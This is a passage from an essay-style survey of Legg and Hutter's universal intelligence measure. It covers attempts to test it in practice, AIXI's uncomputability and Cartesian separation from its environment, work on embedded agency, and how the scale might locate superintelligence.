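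People's results on the C-test and a conventional IQ test had a "high correlation", according to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe. This is encouraging because the C-test's questions came from a mathematical theory, not from psychologists' experience. But IQ tests, like the C-test, ask people to continue sequences, so we would expect some correlation anyway.

Hernández-Orallo planned to give the test to machines as well. Then in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test had important limitations and perhaps measured only part of intelligence.

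### Making the formula practical

To test Legg and Hutter's full definition, which also covers how an agent acts, researchers have to sample from its infinite set of environments, limit how long each one runs, and find a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that this isn't enough. A random sample would keep returning the simplest environments, and many of those are useless because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. Their "anytime" test therefore changes the definition. The complexity of an environment is the length of its program plus the logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond to an action. The agent must always be able to affect its future rewards, which rules out environments where an action can lead to zero reward forever. Rewards range from −1 to 1 and must average zero for an agent that acts at random.

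In one of their examples, a robot sees three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty. It presses a button under one of the cells and gets 1 for the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements, and the white ball is in the first cell in two of them. A robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5, and one that always presses the second or the third averages −0.25. Pressing at random averages zero, as the rules require. A robot that always presses the button under the white ball gets 1 every time.

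The test adapts to the agent. It starts with very simple environments and a time limit of one microsecond, which increases by 50% with each new environment. Complexity goes up after a positive reward and down after a negative one, in proportion to the reward, so an agent can't gain by failing on purpose to get easier tasks. The tester can stop at any time and use the average reward so far as the score.

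These rules make the score depend heavily on speed. A 20-minute test would include about 50 environments, and the first 35 would last less than a second each. A person who needs a second to act would earn nothing in those 35, so their average would be only 0.3 even if they earned full reward in all the others. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let testers choose a longer starting time if they know something about the subject, and also define a version that ignores time. But the choice affects the score, and the original formula doesn't determine it.

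Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose sampling games instead. They also account for computing time, but add a learning phase in which rewards don't count. The agent decides when to end this phase and begin the real evaluation, so it can explore without lowering its score, which it can't do under universal intelligence.

### People against a simple learning program

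Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the anytime test to 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department. They also gave it to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how well each action tends to work out in each situation.

Each exercise took place on a small network of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around it, each repeating a fixed series of moves. Good left rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left punishments. The player had to discover which was which and predict where they would go. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so the display didn't reveal which character was Evil. The seven exercises had between three and nine cells each, and 350 moves in total.

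Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). With only 20 people, this doesn't prove that the two were equal. But the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09, so any advantage the people had on this test was small.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent", and inferred that the test was probably not general enough. They acknowledged that several features of the experiment helped the program. For example, they chose its settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of this kind, and Good and Evil never reacted to what the player did. But they doubted that longer or more complex exercises would help people, who already found some of the patterns very difficult. Q-learning needs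 many attempts to learn, so extra time might have increased its lead.

They thought the main problem might be the choice of environments. In their view, the universal distribution favours very simple patterns and makes rich interaction practically impossible, even in environments with high complexity. They wanted more environments in which the agent builds on earlier knowledge, interacts with others or faces something that reacts to it.

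A year later, much the same team gave a fuller explanation in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012). They pointed out that the environments were small enough for Q-learning's table to cover with some success, and that the exercises were independent, so people couldn't apply what they learned in one to the next. They concluded that the test went in the right direction but still missed some components of intelligence.

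### Algorithmic IQ

In the same year as the experiment with people, Legg and Veness published a test that stays closer to the original formula, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They call the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generate random programs on a reference machine, run each one as an environment, and average the agent's rewards. A program's chance of appearing halves with each extra bit, so the sampling gives shorter programs more weight without anyone having to calculate complexity.

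They chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction for random numbers. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They also ran each program twice, once with the signs of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order Legg and Veness expected, from lowest to highest:

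1. an agent that acts at random
2. an agent that tracks the average reward for each action but ignores its observations
3. basic Q-learning
4. a version of Q-learning that also gives credit to earlier actions when a reward arrives
5. a similar program that adjusts its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI

MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking in shorter trials, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The other five stayed in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score, as expected.

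The samples also show that, at least on this machine, the test is more than a handful of trivial tasks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. Of the 200,000 usable programs Legg and Veness generated, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them.

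The ranking is less informative about the reference machine. Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on BF's tape from 2 to 20, swapped the order of observations and rewards, and raised the limit on computation, and the results were qualitatively the same. But these are all small changes to one language. They say that BF was the first and only machine they tried, which gives them some hope that it isn't special. Leike and Hutter later proved that other machines would reverse the order. All the machines a reasonable person would choose might still give the same ranking, but testing one machine can't establish that.

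Legg and Veness say that experiments can confirm that the theory behaves as expected when approximated, but not that a test of intelligence is correct. AIQ behaved as expected for a random agent and five programs designed to maximise reward, most of them closely related. No person took the test, so it didn't cover the comparison between people and programs that had gone wrong for Insa-Cabrera and colleagues. People couldn't easily take it in this form, because one 100,000-step trial would last about 111 hours at four seconds per move.

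Legg and Veness suspect that the people did no better than Q-learning because the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms. They add that those environments did not come from a universal machine, so the test differed significantly from the formula.

### SuperARC

In *SuperARC* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose a test of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, designed with today's AI systems in mind. Like the C-test, it uses sequences, but the system must supply a formula or program that generates the whole sequence. The idea is that a system that compresses data into a short rule has understood the data and can predict what comes next.

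The main ranking uses 100 short binary sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues divide the correct answers into three kinds. A "print" answer simply repeats the sequence, an "ordinal" answer lists the positions of the ones, and any other correct answer counts as a real attempt to find a rule. If $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are the shares of rules, ordinal answers and prints, the score is

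$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100},$$

where each $\delta$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the answers of that kind are more compressed. A system that correctly prints every sequence therefore can't score above 0.01.

| System | Rule | Ordinal | Print | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude-3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
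| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Claude-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| The team's own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |

ChatGPT-4.5 scored highest of the 28 language models ranked, and 15 scored zero, including most of the newest. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from general intelligence and often get worse from one version to the next. Hector Zenil, the senior author, says in King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* that advanced chatbots can fail at "fundamental abstraction and predictive capabilities".

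These scores are very hard to reconcile with what the models do elsewhere. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues note that results on human-centred benchmarks improved between ChatGPT-4.5 and ChatGPT-5, while the SuperARC score fell from 0.042 to zero. They infer that their test measures something more fundamental than those benchmarks. But a score of zero means a model didn't get a single sequence right, even by copying it. ChatGPT-4o-Mini copied the sequence every time. Programmers rely on the newer models for code that is far harder to write than a command to print a few digits. A more likely explanation is that the newer models tried to find rules and got them wrong, or that they misunderstood what the very short prompt asked for. Either way, the zeros would show a real failure on this task but not a loss of general ability. The ranking also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

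Another problem with the scoring is that a print command is often close to the best possible answer by the standards of algorithmic information theory. There are so few short programs that fewer than one binary string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. An agent that prints a short sequence with no pattern has missed nothing, yet it loses at least 99% of the marks. The choice of reference machine also matters most for strings as short as these.

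The perfect score in the last row isn't an independent result either, because Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use the same method to estimate complexity and to model a perfect test-taker. They say that it excels "by design". The method looks up short blocks of digits in a table compiled by running a huge number of tiny programs, then combines the programs it finds. It can't hold a conversation or plan a journey. If the ranking measured general intelligence, this program would be far more intelligent than every language model, which conflicts with ordinary judgement more than the tie between people and Q-learning does.

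Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at SuperARC without common sense, social intelligence or goal-directed behaviour. They also found that the language models did much better when the test included sequences of ordinary whole numbers. They attributed this to memorisation and used only binary sequences for the main ranking. This is a reasonable precaution, but it also removes the sequences that gave the models the most information to use.

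SuperARC is weak evidence about Legg and Hutter's formula because it shares the formula's mathematics but has no rewards and no environments to explore. Legg and Veness had criticised the C-test as incomplete for the same reason. SuperARC is better read as a narrow test of finding rules in short strings. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect even the most capable AI systems to fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone don't disprove outstanding general intelligence. It also argues that an excellent result on one type of task doesn't establish broad ability.

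### What a poor match shows

When a test ranks agents implausibly, the formula may be flawed, the sample of environments may be too small or too uniform, or the test may depart too far from the formula. Our judgement of the agents could also be mistaken. The Q-learning result is the most useful case because it compares people with a program that hardly anyone considers their equal.

A defender of the formula would argue that the test was a poor measure of universal intelligence. Its designers generated seven small exercises from random networks and fixed patterns, without using a universal machine. The formula covers environments with reactive opponents, but none of the exercises included them. The program also had settings tuned for the task.

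A critic would answer that the tie is roughly what the formula predicts, because it gives the most weight to simple, abstract environments, where a person's knowledge of objects, language and other people is of little use. Legg and Hutter themselves suspected that humans might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms. The critic could add that one of the test's supposed faults comes from the definition, in which the agent meets each environment separately and so can't carry lessons from one to another. A defender can correctly reply that a series of related exercises also counts as one environment, but the program for a series is usually longer than the program for a single exercise, so the series has less weight.

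Both readings fit the 2011 data, but they predict different results for better tests. Researchers could draw environments from several natural programming languages, fix the programs' settings in advance, and give people and programs the same tasks. They could then increase the number of environments and the length of the trials in stages. If people began to outscore the programs as the test came closer to the formula, the defender would be right to blame the original sample. If Q-learning still scored as well as people across these languages, the formula itself would conflict with our ordinary concept of intelligence.

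We can't tell from the existing evidence which to expect. Longer trials helped the most sophisticated agent in AIQ, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues feared that longer trials would help Q-learning in a comparison with people.

NYU Tandon's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games* reports research by Julian Togelius, who helped propose testing intelligence through games, which found that people learned unfamiliar video games far faster than any AI model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse and Blüml, 2025) found that trained game-playing programs could fail when a game became easier, such as when they had to cross a road with no cars. Both results match the common view that people are more adaptable than such programs. But a human victory at video games would not settle whether the definition captures intelligence, because people design these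 games for other people. A test made of them gives human knowledge weight that the formula doesn't.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues propose favouring social and knowledge-rich environments, which would probably produce a better test of what we ordinarily call intelligence. But their proposal raises the same difficulty. If researchers adjust the weights until people beat Q-learning, that ranking is no longer evidence for the formula, because they used it to choose the weights. They would need to check the new weights on agents they hadn't used to set them.

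## An agent with unlimited computation that stands outside the world

Every practical test of universal intelligence has had to replace Kolmogorov complexity with something a computer can calculate. AIXI, the agent with the highest score, is even less practical. No computer could run it, however fast, and it acts on the world from outside, where nothing can damage it. No physical system has these properties, so a theory of such an agent may not describe any possible mind.

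### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI predicts what will happen next from the combined weight of all the programs that fit its history. A computer can estimate this weight by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding each program's weight once its output matches the history. The total only rises, but the computer can't calculate how much is still missing. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print the right digits on the next one, and Turing proved that no general method can identify such programs in advance. A prediction is the ratio of two of these totals, so its estimate can fall as well as rise.

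A quantity is "limit computable" if a program can produce estimates that approach its true value, even though nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. They then prove that under Hutter's original definition, AIXI with an infinite lifetime is not limit computable on at least some reference machines.

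Ties are part of the problem. Suppose two buttons are worth exactly the same. The left button's estimated value might be higher by 0.001 after an hour of calculation, and the right button's by 0.0001 after a day, and no finite calculation can confirm that the true difference is zero. The original definition also includes only futures in which the agent survives forever, which makes values harder to estimate. Leike and Hutter solved the first problem by accepting any action within a small margin of the best, and the second by changing how the agent calculates future reward. The resulting agent is limit computable. Hutter's original definition is not, although he had described AIXI as "only limit-computable" when explaining why he called it a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm.

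Limit computability is also hard to use in practice, because someone who has to act today must stop the program and use its latest answer without knowing how accurate it is. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the procedure becomes an ordinary computable predictor and is no longer guaranteed to succeed on every computable pattern.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

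Hilary Putnam's 1963 construction shows why the guarantee disappears. Putnam was criticising Carnap's logic of induction. He argued that an ideal prediction method should be computable and should eventually detect every pattern a computer can generate. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) examines the proof that no method can do both. For any computable predictor, a program can keep writing whichever digit the predictor gives a lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie, so the predictor never learns the resulting sequence.

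For example, a rule by Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of a 1 as the number of ones so far plus one, divided by the number of digits so far plus two. At the start the chance is 1/2, a tie, so the program writes 0. The chance of a 1 is now 1/3, so it writes 1. The chance is then 1/2 again, and the cycle repeats. Laplace's rule therefore fails on the simple alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A predictor that checks for alternation would predict this sequence correctly, but the same construction would produce a different sequence on which that predictor fails.

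Solomonoff induction escapes Putnam's argument because no program can run it. Putnam took the argument to show that there can be no "cleverest possible" learning machine. He thought scientists could do better than Carnap's method because they invent new theories and test them. Sterkenburg replies that any specific procedure for proposing theories faces the same problem.

A more modest aim is to predict about as well as any computable rival, even one that predicts badly. A weighted average of all computable predictors achieves this. Suppose we measure a predictor's error in bits, so that giving the correct digit a 50% chance adds one bit of error and giving it a 25% chance adds two. If a rival has 1/1024 of the weight in the average, the average's total error will exceed the rival's by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. This bound holds even if the world is not computable.

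But the average is not computable, so it isn't one of the methods it is compared with. Sterkenburg considers including the average by allowing all limit-computable predictors, but each of these fails on some limit-computable sequence. Putnam's argument applies again at every higher level of uncomputability, so no level contains a predictor that is universal for that level.

### Powerful predictors must be complicated

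AIXI's definition fits on one line, but Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no computable agent can be almost as simple and almost as powerful at prediction. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and he allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

His proof uses Putnam's construction. To generate a sequence that a predictor always gets wrong, a program needs only the predictor itself and a short instruction to write the opposite of each prediction. If that instruction takes 50 bits, a predictor of 9,000 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 9,050 bits. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 10,000 bits must be at least about 9,950 bits long. No simple predictor can therefore learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, although simple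 predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always predicts 0 will be right about every digit after the first million.

Legg also proved that predictors only slightly longer than this minimum exist. His predictor stores one number, the count of programs up to the chosen length that print forever. With this number, it can wait until all those programs have produced enough digits, then use one that agrees with the data. No general method can calculate the number, so the proof doesn't show how to build the predictor.

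We can't always recognise such a predictor by mathematical proof either. Legg shows that in any consistent formal system of the relevant kind, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it was about. The program would then be a short description of that predictor, which Legg had already shown can't exist. He estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and so must developing agents that learn from rewards, since they also have to predict.

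These results are less restrictive than they first appear, because the sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. Legg describes one simple predictor that learns every sequence whose first $n$ digits take fewer than $2^n$ steps to generate, for all large enough $n$. No physical process could generate a slower sequence for long, since 300 digits at that rate would take at least $2^{300}$ steps, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

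This simple predictor is also useless, but because it takes too long to run. After seeing $n$ digits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. After 100 digits, that is about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps in total. So for patterns that could occur in our world, prediction is hard mostly because of the time it takes, which AIXI's definition ignores.

### Can an impossible agent be a standard?

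Critics object that an agent that can't exist can't serve as a standard for real agents. Defenders answer that many ideals are useful in science and philosophy. Nobody has perfectly consistent beliefs, but a gambler can still use the rules of probability to see that he is making a mistake. Solomonoff called his theory a kind of "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, in which philosophers look for standards of rationality that people can approximate but never meet.

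The impossibility of building AIXI is a weak objection on its own. No engine can reach the maximum efficiency that the physicist Sadi Carnot derived, but engineers still find that limit useful. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can be at most 50% efficient, so an engineer whose engine reaches 35% knows it can gain at most 15 percentage points. AIXI's score is also a limit that computable agents can approach, as Leike and Hutter showed with lookup tables. But nobody can calculate that score or the score of any realistic agent, or measure how far a machine falls short.

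Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal can even guide researchers. For any computable predictor, one can choose a reference machine and a time limit that make the predictor count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Trying to approximate the ideal therefore excludes no computable predictor, unless someone argues for a particular machine. Every approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* adds that approximations needn't agree with each other even in the long run.

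Copying one feature of an ideal agent can also make a limited agent perform worse. A perfect chess player would consider every possible continuation, but a person who tried this would run out of time on the first move.

The theory still has some practical value. MC-AIXI, one of the agents that Legg and Veness tested, is a working program based on it. The formula also shows why an agent should explore only when it expects to benefit from what it learns. AIXI can therefore be a source of ideas and an upper bound on a defined quantity, but it is a poor standard of comparison and a poor model of how a mind copes with limited time.

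### A player outside the game

Unlimited computing power would not solve a second problem, which is that AIXI is separate from its environment. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that Solomonoff induction is a bad foundation for AI "not because it's an uncomputable idealization, but because it's Cartesian". The term refers to René Descartes, who held that the mind is a separate substance from the body. Similarly, AIXI's environment can send it observations and rewards but can't change its computation.

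*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the difference between an agent outside its world and one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her brain is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and it is far too small to contain a full model of the world. There may be no clear line between her and her surroundings, and she can improve or damage herself.

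AIXI resembles Alexei. Its hypotheses include only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of these environments, so a world that contained AIXI would not be among its hypotheses. A computable approximation of AIXI could in principle exist in a world it can describe, but it would still treat its own actions as coming from outside that world.

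### The anvil

Suppose that a robot follows AIXI's formula as closely as its computer allows. The computer stands on the floor next to it, and an anvil is within reach. If the robot leaves the anvil alone, it expects 500 points of reward over the rest of its life. If it drops the anvil on the computer, either the impact does no harm and a spectator awards a bonus of 10 points, or all observations and rewards stop forever. Let $p$ be the probability the robot gives to the second outcome. It will drop the anvil if

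$$510(1-p) > 500,$$

which means if $p$ is less than about 2%.

Nothing in the formula guarantees that $p$ will be higher than this. The robot has never experienced its own destruction, so it has no direct evidence of what would follow, but it might have indirect evidence. It may have seen anvils crush other machines, or its camera may have gone dark when an engineer unplugged a cable from the computer. Hypotheses in which the computer is fragile and important would then predict the robot's observations better. The designer could also penalise it for risky behaviour, much as pain teaches children to be careful. Even people who believed in an immaterial soul kept out of the way of falling objects. We therefore can't conclude that such a robot would inevitably destroy itself.

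Damage to its thinking is a more serious problem. Suppose the robot earns one point for each game of chess it wins, has 100 games left to play and wins 90% of them. Somebody offers it 20 points for half its processors. If it sold them, it would win only 40% of its games. It should refuse, because 90 points is more than 20 plus 40. But AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future step, so the robot plans as if it will always find the best move. It expects 20 plus 90 points and sells its processors. For the same reason, it would give up no points for better ones.

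Experience may not correct this mistake. After the sale, the robot will make worse moves and lose more games. But its hypotheses predict only the results of its moves, not which moves it will make, so it can learn that bad moves lose games without learning that the sale caused the bad moves.

The universal intelligence score accounts for the anvil better than for the processors. An environment can imitate a fatal accident by giving no further reward after a certain action, so agents that avoid such actions tend to score higher. But no environment can change the agent's policy, which is fixed for every possible history before the test begins. An agent therefore gets no credit for knowing its own limits. We count this as a sign of intelligence in people, for example when a pilot realises she is too tired to fly.

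The boundary also rules out having a copy of oneself in the world. Demski and Garrabrant mention the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its twin's choice as fixed will defect, since this earns more whatever the twin does, so two such agents get 1 point each. If an agent instead assigns probability $q$ to its twin making the same choice, it expects $3q$ points from cooperating and $5 - 4q$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is more than 5/7. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence about the twin's in this way. AIXI can't fully represent the question, because no hypothesis it considers contains an exact copy of AIXI.

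### Software and the thing that runs it

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a related objection, sometimes called computational dualism. A program does nothing until something interprets it. Bennett writes the system as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the agent's program, $f_2$ is the interpreter that runs it, and $f_3$ is the body and the world. How well the system performs depends on all three. If an interpreter swapped the commands for "up" and "down", excellent software for flying a drone would crash the drone. Bennett concludes that claims about the performance of software alone are subjective.

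This is a good warning against calling a program superintelligent without saying what it will run on. It is less damaging to Legg and Hutter's definition, which scores policies, not program code. The drone software produces one policy with the normal interpreter and another with the faulty one, and each policy has its own score. Bennett supports the objection with Leike and Hutter's proof that the ranking of agents depends on the reference machine. But that machine is used to measure the complexity of environments, not to run the agent, so the score depends on an arbitrary choice for a different reason from the one the drone illustrates.

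Bennett's solution is to make the agent part of reality from the start. He describes tasks instead of a separate environment, and treats the agent's thoughts and movements as part of the same physical system. An agent should choose the "weakest" set of rules that fits its experience, meaning the one that would let it complete the most tasks, whereas AIXI would favour the simplest. Bennett assumes that rules are built from a finite stock of basic statements, so a computer can find the weakest set, though this may take a very long time. In his experiments, weak rules generalised substantially better than short ones.

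However, the number of tasks a set of rules covers depends on which basic statements are in the vocabulary, so the choice of vocabulary still needs to be justified. Bennett would say that physical reality determines the vocabulary. That may be true of one machine, but comparing machines with different sensors and bodies would require a common vocabulary.

### Putting the agent back into the world

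Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who devised the delusion box, moved AIXI's framework into the physical world in stages. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, they considered an agent whose memory is part of the environment, so the environment can alter it. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they first had the agent share storage with the environment, then had the environment perform all the agent's computations too. They call the result the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment. The environment's limits on time and space apply to such an agent, so selling half its processors would affect its own computation.

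In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) agree that this approach seems to capture every problem of embeddedness. But in the approach's most extreme form, the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory, and they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

Reasoning about oneself also causes new difficulties. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If the agent knows that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10. Calculating what it would get if it took the $10 then means dividing zero by zero.

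An agent that relies on logical proofs can do even worse. Suppose it looks for a proof of how much each choice would earn, takes the $5 if it proves that this is better, and otherwise takes the $10. In standard logic, any statement of the form "if A, then B" is true when A is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Löb's theorem implies that, given enough time, the agent will find a proof of this statement and take the $5 because of it. AIXI avoids such traps because it never predicts its own choice.

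A different approach is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano made this possible in 2015 with "reflective oracles". A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to output a 1, even if the program can consult the same oracle. A program like Putnam's, which queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite, would cause a contradiction if the oracle always gave the same answer. The oracle avoids this by answering at random. If it gives each answer half the time, the program also outputs a 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

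With such an oracle, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. A world can therefore contain several of these agents, each able to form accurate hypotheses about the others. A limit-computable reflective oracle exists, so the agent is in one respect closer to a real program than the original AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but they see its unlimited computation as a serious limitation because it makes it unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

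### Does the obvious repair fail?

Wyeth and Hutter also studied the simplest way to put AIXI in its own model, which is to treat its actions and observations as one long sequence and predict both with Solomonoff induction. They call the resulting agent "joint AIXI". Researchers had usually assumed that this approach would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

The assumption turned out to be partly right. If an environment repeats the agent's last action back to it, AIXI's method of prediction learns this rule whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI's method never fully learns the rule for some uncomputable sequences of actions, because its attempt to model the actions spoils its predictions of the observations.

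A small change removes this failure. The probabilities in Solomonoff induction can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales them to add up to one at each step, its predictions eventually become correct in every deterministic computable environment that never stops, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

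The negative result is also limited because its proof lets an adversary choose the actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce a sequence that misleads it. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in practice. The proofs therefore establish neither the common claim that AIXI can't be embedded nor the claim that the problem has been solved.

### Agents that predict themselves

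The most developed reply is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, with Hutter as a co-author. Each of their agents has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about the world. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent can cooperate because it infers that its copy will probably make the same choice.

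The central assumption is that the agent starts with a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives a nonzero probability to the universe it actually lives in. This is demanding because the true universe includes how the agent and all the other agents learn and decide. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, the agents' predictions converge to the truth and their behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly as well as it can, judged by its own beliefs.

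Meulemans and colleagues then use reflective oracles to construct agents that satisfy the condition while still considering every computable universe. These agents favour simple universes, as AIXI favours simple environments. A universe in which two agents share a design has a shorter description than one in which their designs are unrelated, because one piece of code can serve for both. On this theory, expecting similar agents to act alike therefore follows from Occam's razor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, as a result, the agents always start out treating their own policy as at least slightly informative about the rest of the universe.

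Self-prediction could also help the robot that sold its processors. If it predicted its later moves instead of assuming they would be perfect, it could learn that it plays worse chess after smaller losses of computing power. It would then have a reason to refuse the offer.

However, the theory's universal agents rely on an oracle rather than a robot's processors, so the theory doesn't explain how a small mind should model a world too large to fit inside it, which is one of Emmy's main difficulties. The agents also still exchange actions and observations with the rest of the universe in an orderly sequence, but an anvil can break the channel that carries them.

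The equilibrium is also weaker than it may seem, because an agent can choose the best action according to its own beliefs and still do badly. Its predictions of what actually happens become accurate, but it may remain wrong about actions it never tries. The dogmatic AIXI that always guesses "one" is behaving sensibly, given its belief that it would get no further reward after any other guess.

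## What the scale says about superintelligence

Suppose that universal intelligence does measure intelligence, and that everyone has agreed on a reference machine. We could then try to locate superintelligence on the scale. Genewein and colleagues attempt something like this in their Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop once it reaches the human level.

### Regions on a continuum

AIXI is at the top of the continuum of scores, with two kinds of system below it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't qualify as ASI because it is superhuman in only one domain. A system that matched human experts in every domain without surpassing them would fall somewhere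 between AGI and ASI.

To make superintelligence more concrete, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. A superintelligent system would reliably do better than these experts in a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without this restriction, humans could in theory match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer.

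Genewein and colleagues say their use of the score is "not literal". The formula gives them a reason to treat intelligence as a matter of degree, so they don't need an exact threshold for AGI or ASI. It also gives the continuum an end point and identifies the agent that does best as the range of tasks widens.

Almost everything else in the report relies on the informal definitions. The report describes four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithms, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that helps to build better AI. None of these depends on the formula. The report's main reason for doubting that AI would stop at the human level is that computers have advantages over brains. An engineer can copy a trained system along with everything it has learned, run it faster or give it more memory. This argument doesn't depend on the formula either.

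Under the informal definition, working ten times faster is part of what makes the imagined system superintelligent, but under the formula, speed adds nothing to universal intelligence because no environment changes until the agent acts.

We also have to decide whether we are scoring a trained model or the method used to train it. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without any data, whereas a modern language model has already trained on much of the internet. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest comparing AIXI with the training method, or comparing the trained model with a version of AIXI that has seen the same data.

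Similarly, an agent can't raise its score by improving itself, because its policy already covers everything it would ever do, including anything it does after rewriting its own code. To say that a system has moved up the scale, we have to treat the improved version as a new agent. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that a system may have no fixed identity if it can rewrite even the parts by which it recognises itself. This matters for whether the original system still exists, but we can score each version without answering that question.

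### A scale whose gaps have no fixed meaning

Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists several objections by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, including that it isn't clear how to measure the intelligence that is supposed to explode. Universal intelligence seems to answer this objection.

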